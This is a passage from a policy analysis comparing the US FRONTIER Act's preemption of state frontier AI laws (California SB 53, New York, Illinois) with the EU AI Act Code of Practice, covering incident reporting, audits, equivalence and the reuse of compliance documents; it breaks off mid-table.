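The states might never apply these tests to the FRONTIER Act, because Section 9 bars them from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the three state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three laws as targets.

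Courts could read the word "new" in section 9 in two ways. If it means obligations beyond those in the federal act, section 9 displaces the existing state laws, as the sponsors intend. If it means obligations that a state creates after the act passes, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 could all survive, because states had already enacted them. Section 9 bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which favours the first reading, although a state could answer that the ban on enforcement is also needed for laws passed later. A sponsor's summary may help a judge understand the act's purpose, but it isn't part of the statute.

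On the first reading, a developer would have no state reporting duty left to satisfy. On the second, it would have to report to the Under Secretary and to all three states, so it would have good reason to want the federal rule designated.

The developer in the earlier example learns at noon on March 1 of deaths caused with its stolen model weights. Under the state laws alone, it must report to New York and Illinois by noon on March 4 and to California by March 16. If California and New York designated the FRONTIER Act's reporting rule and the developer opted in, it would send one report to the Under Secretary by March 4, with a copy to New York, and a separate report to Illinois. Under preemption, it would send only the federal report.

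Preemption is therefore simpler for the developer, which would not have to file a declaration or check whether a state had revoked anything. It also removes the risk, present under designation, that one late report could violate both federal law and the law of each state where the developer had opted in. Under section 9, a late report would violate only federal law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and each day counting as a separate violation.

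The states would keep a role, but under federal law. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports sent to the Under Secretary and could then sue a developer for breaking the federal rules. The state would have better access to information than under California's designation clause, which doesn't guarantee it any federal reports, but less control over enforcement. A suit by the US Attorney General over the same violation would prevent the state from suing while the federal case was pending, and would put any case the state had already brought on hold.

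Preemption would also cover more companies than the federal duties do. Section 9 protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size, while the reporting duty applies only above 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. A state could not require incident reports for models just below the threshold, even though the federal government would not require them either. Under designation, a state law continues to cover whatever the federal standard leaves out.

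Some state rules would probably survive preemption. The three areas do not clearly include whistleblower protection, which California and Illinois provide and the FRONTIER Act does not. New York's requirement for an ownership disclosure statement is less certain to survive. The statement reveals little about catastrophic risk, but section 9 also mentions registration as a condition of developing or releasing a model.

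### The gap between repeal and replacement

Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would displace state law on the day the bill took effect. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to create the channel for reporting incidents. Until the channel opened, a developer could be free of any duty to report to a state office without having a working federal one to report to. Developers would have to tell law enforcement about emergencies within 24 hours even without the channel, but less urgent incidents could go unreported for months.

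The wait for audits would be longer. Large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The very largest companies would face a stricter review of whether their safety measures are adequate, starting only a year after the Under Secretary had licensed a verifier able to do it. One supporter of the bill, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

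Congress could delay section 9 until the reporting channel opens and keep state audit rules in force until federal audits begin, which seems a modest request. Designation avoids a gap between state and federal rules because a state should not approve a federal standard for incident reports until that standard exists.

The June draft would have displaced more state laws than the FRONTIER Act, but its ban would have ended after three years, while the FRONTIER Act's has no end date. The draft barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) lists a California law on training data summaries and part of another on watermarking among the ban's targets. Once the ban ended, state laws still on the books could have become enforceable again alongside the federal reporting duty, and California could have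 considered designating that duty.

### What a federal minimum would change

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June draft of the bipartisan AI regulation bill contained a much narrower ban, but industry, civil society and labor groups still opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors then limited preemption to catastrophic risk, which won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to a later release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

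On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act immediately on AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revisions, like the outline of a separate proposal called the SAFE AI Act, would keep stricter state rules, though how much they keep will depend on the final wording. Time is short because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed must start again in the next one.

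If federal law became a minimum, developers would again have to report to several governments, and states could use the designation clauses to accept the federal rule in place of their own. More states could do so if the minimum were stricter. But a state that later shortened its deadline to 24 hours for every incident could not treat a 72-hour federal rule as equivalent, and developers would have to meet both.

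Congress could also protect stricter state rules while displacing equal or weaker ones. Designation would then matter much less, because most of the surviving rules would be too strict for the federal standard to replace. It could still apply in the narrow case where a state rule went slightly further than the federal one but was still "substantially equivalent" to it. Designation could apply to more rules if Congress simply allowed state rules to continue alongside the federal minimum.

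Under a federal minimum, it can also be unclear which rule is stricter. A state might require reports within 48 hours but only after a death, while the federal rule allowed 72 hours and covered incidents without injuries. Congress would need to say whether courts should compare each provision separately or the reporting systems as a whole. Otherwise, developers might not know which deadline applied until after an incident.

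### One national rule or stronger state rules

President Trump has called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed creating one by writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach called "reverse federalism". Representative Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, for its uniform standards (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

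Only three states have frontier AI laws, and developers can use much of the same work to comply with all of them, so the complaint about 50 different regimes exaggerates the present problem. More states may follow, though. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Virginia has ordered a study of a possible system of independent verifiers. Complying with another set of audit rules could cost developers much more than sending another copy of an incident report.

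A better argument for national rules is what the FRONTIER Act would add to state law. Its definition of a reportable incident is broader than the states', and the largest developers would face outside review of whether their safety measures were adequate, not just whether they had followed them. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. California's and New York's frontier laws give the officials who receive reports no comparable power.

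Those powers would be of little use without a competent office to exercise them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above normal government rates. The July bill contains neither provision, and it creates the Under Secretary through a definition while giving that person nearly all the work. Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objects to replacing named state laws with a federal version that might not survive review.

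States can also improve rules that Congress later adopts. The June draft used California's 15-day deadline, while the July bill used the 72-hour deadline already in the New York and Illinois laws. There is no evidence that the state deadlines caused the change, but they gave the bill's sponsors a stricter example to follow. Section 9 would stop states from setting more such examples in these areas.

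For incident reporting, a federal minimum with designation looks like the better compromise. Developers could send one report where the rules are close enough, and states could still rely on their own laws if the new federal office were late or ineffective. This compromise is harder to defend for audits, because a second outside review can take months and give more people access to a company's most sensitive information. Congress therefore has more reason to set one national rule for audits, provided it leaves Illinois's audits in place until the federal ones have begun.

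## What following the EU Code of Practice proves under EU law

The EU gives developers more choice than the American states do in how they show compliance. A provider can show that it has met the AI Act's duties by following the Code of Practice or a harmonised standard, or by another method the European Commission finds adequate. None of these routes gives legal weight to compliance with a foreign law, but the last one lets a provider submit documents it wrote for another government.

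### Three routes, two of them open

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text of the law as of July 27, 2026, gives providers three ways to show compliance, and *Article 55* repeats them for models with systemic risk. A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Complying with a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

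For now, providers seem able to show compliance only through the Code or alternative means. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the Code as a temporary tool until standards exist, and no harmonised standard for these models appears to have replaced it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, orders new work on standards, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as AI used as a safety component in a medical device. Standards for those systems ran so late that lawmakers postponed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so a standard for frontier models may not come soon either. If the standards bodies fail to deliver one, the Commission can write common specifications instead, which would carry the same presumption of conformity.

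If the word "until" in Articles 53 and 55 is read literally, companies could no longer rely on the Code once a standard is published, even if they had built their procedures around it. They could probably still offer their Code documents as alternative means of compliance, but they would have to persuade the Commission that the documents were adequate.

### Why the Code is weaker than a presumption

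A recital in the Omnibus states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, don't create rules, but Articles 53 and 55 already supported this reading because they mention a presumption only for harmonised standards. Many descriptions of the Code blur its legal effect. For example, an explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes following the Code as giving a presumption of conformity.

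The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A provider that follows the Code must offer this as evidence of compliance, and the AI Office decides whether it is good enough. Under a presumption of compliance, which would not be conclusive either, the AI Office would first have to produce evidence of non-compliance.

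Suppose a developer concludes in its risk report that its model would give little help to someone making a biological weapon. The AI Office suspects that the tests were too easy but has no results of its own. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard for such tests, the AI Office could not rely on suspicion and would probably have to evaluate the model itself. If it had followed the Code instead, the AI Office could reply that the tests did not yet demonstrate compliance and ask for better ones.

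A presumption would be much less useful to the developer if the AI Office had already tested the model and found that it gave dangerous help. It might also do little to protect the developer from a fine, because the Commission would probably have to prove an infringement with or without it. The presumption is most useful earlier, when there is little evidence and the developer and the AI Office disagree about how much testing is enough.

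The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to strengthen a code by giving it "general validity" across the EU. The original Article 56, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, let the Commission do this by approving the code through an implementing act, which is a binding decision on how to apply the law. Lawmakers deleted this power because they thought codes with such limited legal effect did not need it. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. It and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the present Code adequate. That finding lets providers rely on the Code in general, but it does not certify any company's documents.

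### What a signatory produces

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. A signatory first writes a framework that sets out how much risk it considers acceptable and what protections it will add as its models become more dangerous. The signatory must also use the framework to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, and to explain whether and how outside parties, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead with a model.

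The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to it. At least once a year after release, the company must assess whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is still adequate.

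Each model also needs its own report. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report must describe the model and explain how the company assessed and reduced the model's risks, and the company must send it to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. The Code allows a short delay if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report. The company does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model.

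The model report must include any reports by independent outside evaluators. The Code requires such evaluations in addition to the company's own. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes this requirement as an answer to concerns about companies "grading their own homework". But the Code makes exceptions for similarly safe models and for companies that find no qualified evaluators. A company that finds none must have searched early and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

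The exception for a lack of evaluators could matter for some time, because the European Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first. It promised to take this into account in enforcement. A model report that satisfies the Code may therefore contain no independent test of the model, so another regulator that wanted an outside audit would have to check each report for one.

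After a serious incident, the signatory reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. In the earlier example, the developer that learned of such a theft on March 1 would have to report it by March 6, two days after New York's deadline and ten days before California's. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

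| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Unredacted access within five business days | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | The full report before release, or an interim one if delayed | A summary of results and protections, on the same condition |
| Outside evaluations | Any available reports, as part of the model report | No separate duty to publish |
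| Incident reports | First report in 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report | No duty to publish |

The public therefore sees much less than the AI Office does. A company can leave security details and sensitive commercial information out of the summaries. It doesn't have to publish a summary of a model report if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish the framework itself, with redactions. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act, so a regulator elsewhere would normally have to ask the developer for the full documents.

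### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission does not explain why the list is shorter, but companies may withdraw at any time.

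xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It can therefore rely on the Code for the duties that matter most to frontier regulation, but it must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also missing from the list of signatories, though absence alone doesn't show that a company refused. A provider that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market has the same legal duties whether or not it signs. This is true even if anyone can download the model, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

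The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the Code covers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. Many signatories build smaller models, and companies with no systemic-risk model can still sign the chapter. Meta's absence therefore leaves a larger gap in coverage than one missing signatory normally would.

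### How signing affects supervision and fines

The European Commission has promised signatories lighter supervision. According to its *General FAQ*, it will focus on whether they follow the Code. Other providers must report their measures and explain how these satisfy the AI Act. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

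When setting a fine, the Commission may also count commitments that a company has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. This suggests that the Commission could fine a company that has kept its commitments, since there would be no fine to reduce if following the Code ruled out an infringement.

These benefits are weaker than legal rights because they rest mostly on Commission policy. The Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines, and their use of the word "may" leaves it free to give no reduction. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign each new version. The Commission has not explained what happens to a company that continues to follow the old version instead.

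The AI Office can now use its full powers, but it describes informal talks with companies, called technical compliance dialogues, as its "first tool of choice". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that when these talks are not enough, the AI Office may use formal powers, such as ordering a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. These powers also apply to companies that signed the Code, and an investigation can start without a suspicious model report. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model and want to report a violation.

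### Californian documents as alternative means

The AI Act does not limit where a provider's alternative means of compliance come from. A developer that has not signed the Code could send the AI Office its SB 53 framework and transparency report. But this would be evidence reuse rather than deemed compliance. The AI Office would also have no Californian decision to defer to, because no state official approves a framework before the developer publishes it.

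The Commission suggests that non-signatories carry out a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's, so the Code is the benchmark even for them. For SB 53 documents, the analysis could start with the four duties in *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the legal text.

| AI Act duty | What SB 53 documents can contribute | What the AI Office would still need |
|---|---|---|
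| Evaluate the model | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Detailed methods and results, and tests for other systemic risks |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Risk thresholds and protections for catastrophic risk | Coverage of harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
| Report serious incidents | Procedures for finding and handling critical safety incidents | Reports sent to the AI Office, including on some incidents that California does not cover |
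| Protect the model and its infrastructure | Measures to secure unreleased model weights | Security for released models and physical infrastructure |

The developer could reuse much of its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It could fill some gaps by sending unredacted documents in place of the published ones. Manipulation and fundamental rights would be harder to cover, because SB 53 doesn't require a developer to test for them, and a developer that had never done so would have to do more than rewrite its report.

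The AI Office cannot simply accept compliance with California's SB 53, as the rules on incident reporting show. If someone copies a model's weights, the theft is a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it causes death or injury. The AI Office considers a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if nobody is hurt. A developer that finds no sign of injury and doesn't report the theft could therefore break EU law while complying fully with SB 53.

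Developers that have signed the Code gain little from this route, since they already produce fuller documents for the AI Office. Meta, which has not signed, has more reason to use it. If Meta trains a model above California's threshold, it will have to write an SB 53 framework anyway and could base its EU submission on that. Doing so would save some drafting and testing, but Meta would still face the closer supervision that comes with not signing.

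The AI Office also has a practical reason to prefer the Code. Checking documents with a common structure takes less expert time than assessing a different method for every company. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A developer that submits Californian documents without a careful gap analysis can therefore expect many questions.

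Signatories can also reuse foreign work. The Code does not require them to repeat earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate, and they may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. A test a developer ran for its Californian report could therefore go into its EU model report if it was thorough enough. The AI Office would treat it like any other test.

### Foreign auditors and Article 39

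The AI Act has one provision for recognising assessments from other countries. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, an assessment body established in a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of a notified body, an organisation that EU governments authorise to check products. The foreign body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* links the provision to the EU's World Trade Organization commitments on technical barriers to trade.

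Illinois's independent auditors could not do a notified body's job for a frontier model, because notified bodies do not assess these models. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 39* limits conformity assessment to the requirements for high-risk AI systems, and notified bodies check some of these systems before they reach the market. General-purpose models go through no such procedure, and the AI Office supervises their providers directly.

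If a company builds a frontier model into a medical device, the device's AI system may need an assessment by a notified body, and a foreign body could carry it out under a suitable agreement. That assessment would cover the system but not the developer's duties for the underlying model. Even for systems, Article 39 will have limited use at first, because the Omnibus delayed the main high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

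An Illinois audit could still help a developer as evidence, because its findings on the company's framework and transparency would be useful to the AI Office when it examines the company. But the audit does not have to test the model itself, so it would not by itself satisfy the Code's requirement for outside model evaluations, even if the auditor was independent.

### No equivalence procedure for foreign frontier laws

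The AI Act contains no procedure for declaring a foreign frontier law equivalent to its own rules. The Commission cannot approve SB 53 as a substitute for Article 55 in the way that California could approve a federal reporting rule. Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches", according to Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*. That phrase concerns how a code is written and does not allow a company to follow a foreign law instead.

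EU lawmakers have written equivalence rules for high-risk AI systems. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit certain duties for these systems where EU product law already gives equal or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must specify which systems and duties this covers by August 2, 2027. Another amendment treats high-risk systems as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Both provisions recognize equivalence only with other EU laws, and neither covers frontier models.

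There is good reason not to extend equivalence decisions to SB 53 as a whole, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harms that Article 55 covers. Such a decision would let developers stop assessing those harms. A narrower decision, limited for example to the assessment of biological weapons risk, would avoid that problem, but lawmakers would have to amend the AI Act to create one.

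The Commission could take a more modest step under the present law by publishing a model gap analysis for SB 53 documents, showing which parts it would usually accept as alternative means and what developers would need to add. The AI Office would still judge each submission, so no developer would gain a presumption of conformity. But companies would know before release which tests they could reuse, and the AI Office would spend less time asking different companies for the same missing information.

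## Using EU compliance as evidence in the United States and elsewhere

The AI Office may accept Californian documents as part of a provider's alternative means of compliance, but no American state gives formal credit for following the EU Code. OpenAI asked California to do so in 2025, while legislators were still amending SB 53, but they did not adopt the idea. A developer can still take much of what it must publish in California from work it has already done for the AI Office.

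### OpenAI's proposal

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 11, 2025. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked the state to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" once they had signed either a parallel framework such as the EU Code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This deemed compliance would have covered everything California might require. OpenAI stood to qualify on both grounds, since it had just announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to evaluations with CAISI.

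Lehane argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, so a second set would cause duplication and inconsistency. He also argued that national bodies can run tests that a state cannot, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He warned that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules slowed their American competitors. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) added that some of the 1,000 or so AI bills then before state legislatures could become a patchwork that slowed innovation without improving safety.

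The argument about testing is the strongest of these, because a federal agency can get classified data on nuclear weapons and a state emergency office is unlikely to. But SB 53 did not require the state to test models itself. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a Substack critique of the letter, points out that California can require published safety protocols and incident reports without doing any classified work. Federal test results may also stay secret, in which case Californians would learn nothing from them.

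The argument about China is weaker. SB 53 makes no exception for foreign companies, although California might struggle to collect a penalty from one. Under OpenAI's proposal, a Chinese developer could also have signed the Code and claimed the same exemption.

The main flaw in OpenAI's proposal was that a company would have earned credit for signing the Code, even if it didn't comply. A signatory that never wrote a model report would have broken its promise to the EU, but California would have had nothing to enforce. SB 53's clause on federal standards is much stricter because it gives credit only for meeting the standard.

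For the first seven months after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, the EU could not have enforced its rules either, because the Commission did not yet have the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. A signatory with poor risk management would have faced no penalty under either frontier law during that time. The AI Act also covers only models on the EU market. If a company had released a model only in the United States, the Code would not have required a model report, and California would have waived its own requirement for one.

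Agreements with CAISI would have been an even poorer substitute. They are voluntary, focus on national security, and do not require a company to publish a safety framework or report incidents to California's authorities. *The Safe Harbor Trap* makes a similar objection to the Code, which is also voluntary, but that objection is less convincing because the AI Act binds providers whether or not they sign the Code. California would still have had to rely on the Commission to enforce the Act.

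The same critique accepts that states should align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork, as long as they can still enforce their own rules. OpenAI could have met much of this concern with a narrower request, such as asking California to accept a developer's EU documents only if the developer published them, sent its incident reports to the state as well, and faced a state penalty for breaking the Code. That would have been close to the clause California wrote for federal standards.

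### What SB 53 does with outside standards

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. His signing statement called it a blueprint for other states, especially while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lets the Office of Emergency Services (OES) designate only federal documents, and only for incident reporting, so OES could not designate the EU's incident rules even if they matched California's word for word. The Illinois bill SB 3444 included an idea close to OpenAI's, but it stalled in committee.

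A developer can still use its EU compliance work informally in its Californian framework. A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The legislature did not define these terms. The Code isn't a technical standard, and only the EU has endorsed it, so calling it an international standard would be hard to justify. A developer could more easily present it as an industry-consensus best practice, since most of its main competitors have signed it.

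The label has little practical effect, because citing the Code does not exempt a company from anything. A developer that reused its entire EU framework in California would still have to check that the framework covered all ten topics on the state's list, including catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

Copying a promise from an EU framework into a Californian one can also create a new duty. Large developers must follow their own Californian frameworks. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff from the research organisation METR, Kodama and Chen (2026) stress that these commitments are legally binding. California's attorney general may therefore be able to enforce the copied promise, but keeping it doesn't satisfy any other Californian duty.

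A company could object that SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so promises about other risks are not part of the framework even if they appear in the same document. The objection is plausible for a promise about election interference, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out, but it would be much less persuasive for a promise about securing model weights.

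### One document or several

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code and are large enough to fall under SB 53's heavier duties, but they have organised their public documents differently.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for use in both California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The document is the complete framework that SB 53 requires in California, but only the public summary of the fuller framework that the AI Office sees in the EU. In it, OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the Code.

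The document covers cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI sets out three capability tiers for each of the first three. It has no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach there exploratory, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Manipulation is also the only one of the four risks that the Code, but not SB 53, requires companies to assess, so the document is not equally detailed for both regimes even though it is used for both.

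Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company described it as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and said it covered cyber offence, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, the list of risks on Anthropic's Transparency Hub also included harmful manipulation. The Code is the most likely reason for the addition, because California does not require companies to cover that risk.

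OpenAI and Anthropic also keep separate voluntary policies, the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google appears to use one document for both compliance and voluntary policy. The April 17 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) opens by describing a set of protocols for severe risks from advanced models, and the opening does not suggest that the document is mainly for compliance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, tentatively welcomes the lack of a separate compliance framework and calls the split at the other two companies unnecessary.

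| Company | Public framework for legal duties | Separate voluntary policy | Treatment of harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework | Included, without risk tiers |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Included by July 2026 |
| Google | Apparently its general Frontier Safety Framework | None apparent | Included, with critical capability levels |

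Companies have a legal reason for the split. If a company uses its Californian framework to promise more than the law requires, it can face a penalty for falling short, and it must publicly justify any material change to the framework. A separate voluntary policy lets the company make such promises without taking on those duties, although SB 53 still bans materially misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

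The public may lose from this arrangement. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. If so, the attorney general can enforce the compliance document, but the company makes some of its most important decisions under a different one. A single framework avoids that problem but gives the company's lawyers a reason to make every promise in it more cautious.

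Companies that want to start from the EU's requirements can use METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template. It draws mainly on the Code, though METR warns that it may not fully comply. A company that uses one document under several laws can also repeat the same weakness under each. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority for decisions. If a framework doesn't specify when a model becomes too dangerous to release, neither the AI Office nor California can easily show that the company broke it.

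### From an EU model report to a Californian transparency report

A large developer that has finished its EU model report on a new model still has to write a public version for California's transparency report, although OpenAI treats the two reports as the same document. The AI Office receives the model report in confidence, while SB 53 requires the developer to publish the transparency report on its website.

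| California requires the developer to publish | What EU documents can supply | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Its website and a way for people to contact it | Contact details for the AI Office and for companies building on the model | Open a contact route to everyone |
| Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Much of this, from the model report and the Code's separate Model Documentation | Fill any gaps and publish it |
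| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Assessments of weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks | Check them against California's definitions, then summarise them |
| How far outside evaluators took part | Outside evaluators' reports, if there are any | State the extent, even if it was none |
| Other steps taken under its Californian framework | Descriptions of protections and the decision to release | Match them to the promises in that framework |

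The developer can easily supply the basic facts, but the model report may not contain them all. The Code's Transparency chapter also requires Model Documentation, which the AI Office sees only on request. According to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy of the Code, signatories must publish contact details so that the AI Office and companies that build on the model can reach them. California's contact requirement is wider, because any member of the public must be able to reach the developer.

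Developers save the most work by reusing their risk assessments. Kodama and Chen list weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control as the risks that signatories must assess. A developer can leave the results on manipulation out of its Californian report. But it must also check for the risk of a model committing murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, which the Code does not list separately. OpenAI includes such crimes under loss of control. A developer whose loss-of-control tests looked only at whether a model could escape shutdown would still need to assess the risk of these crimes.

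If a developer relied on one of the Code's exceptions and used no independent evaluators, California would still accept a report that said so. The developer would have to disclose this publicly, whereas the EU requires it to tell only the AI Office.

Differences in timing can also cause trouble. In the EU, the full model report can sometimes follow an interim one, but SB 53 requires the transparency report before or at the same time as release. A developer could therefore have more time to finish its confidential report than its public one. After release, the EU requirement is stricter. Signatories must keep their model reports up to date, while California requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. OpenAI plans to consider every six months whether the model reports on its most capable models need updating.

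#### What is secret in one place and public in the other

California law has no equivalent of the Code's exceptions to publishing a summary of the model report. It lets developers redact sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

A developer would be unwise to publish the model report with only the sensitive parts redacted. The full report may explain how the company's protections work and where they fail, which could help an attacker. A short summary is safer, but it can mislead. If an EU report showed that a model gave dangerous help in two of ten tests, and the developer mentioned only the other eight in its California summary, it could be making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

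EU evidence could help a developer in a dispute over such a statement. SB 53 does not penalise a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The developer could produce the tests in its model report to show why it believed what it published. A Californian court would decide how much weight to give them. The AI Office's failure to object would be weak support, since a company does not need the Office's approval before releasing a model.

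By contrast, OES keeps developers' regular summaries of internal-use risks confidential, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. The EU model report is a poor source for these summaries because the developer prepares it when a model is about to go on the market. A company may use a model internally for months before then, or never release it.

For an ordinary release, the developer should not need to repeat good tests, but it will need a new public summary and probably some extra checks. Kodama and Chen note that New York requires a more detailed framework than California does, so a detailed EU framework may save more drafting in New York.

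Developers can also send EU documents to regulators in other countries, such as South Korea or Japan. Signing the Code does not oblige those regulators to accept the documents, so their value depends on each country's own law.

### A theft of model weights that injures nobody

Incident reports are harder to reuse because the laws differ on which events count as incidents. Suppose a developer that has signed the Code learns on March 1, 2027, that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest frontier model. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy.

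The EU's five-day deadline applies, so the developer must report to the AI Office by March 6. According to Kodama and Chen, its reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures.

Neither California nor New York requires a report, because a theft of weights counts there only if it causes death or injury. The other categories don't apply either, because no catastrophic harm has occurred, the developer has not lost control of a model in a way that hurt someone, and the model has not deceived anyone.

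The value of the weights doesn't change this. They may have cost more than $1 billion to produce, and California counts intangible property when measuring catastrophic harm. But the harm must come from an incident in which the model itself does something on the state's list, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A person stealing the weights does not meet that condition. A fall in the company's share price would not count either, because SB 53 excludes losses in the value of equity.

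Suppose that on April 10 the developer learns that someone has used the stolen model to cause a death. The theft then becomes a critical safety incident in both states.

| | Developer learns of the theft on March 1 | Developer learns of a resulting death on April 10 |
|---|---|---|
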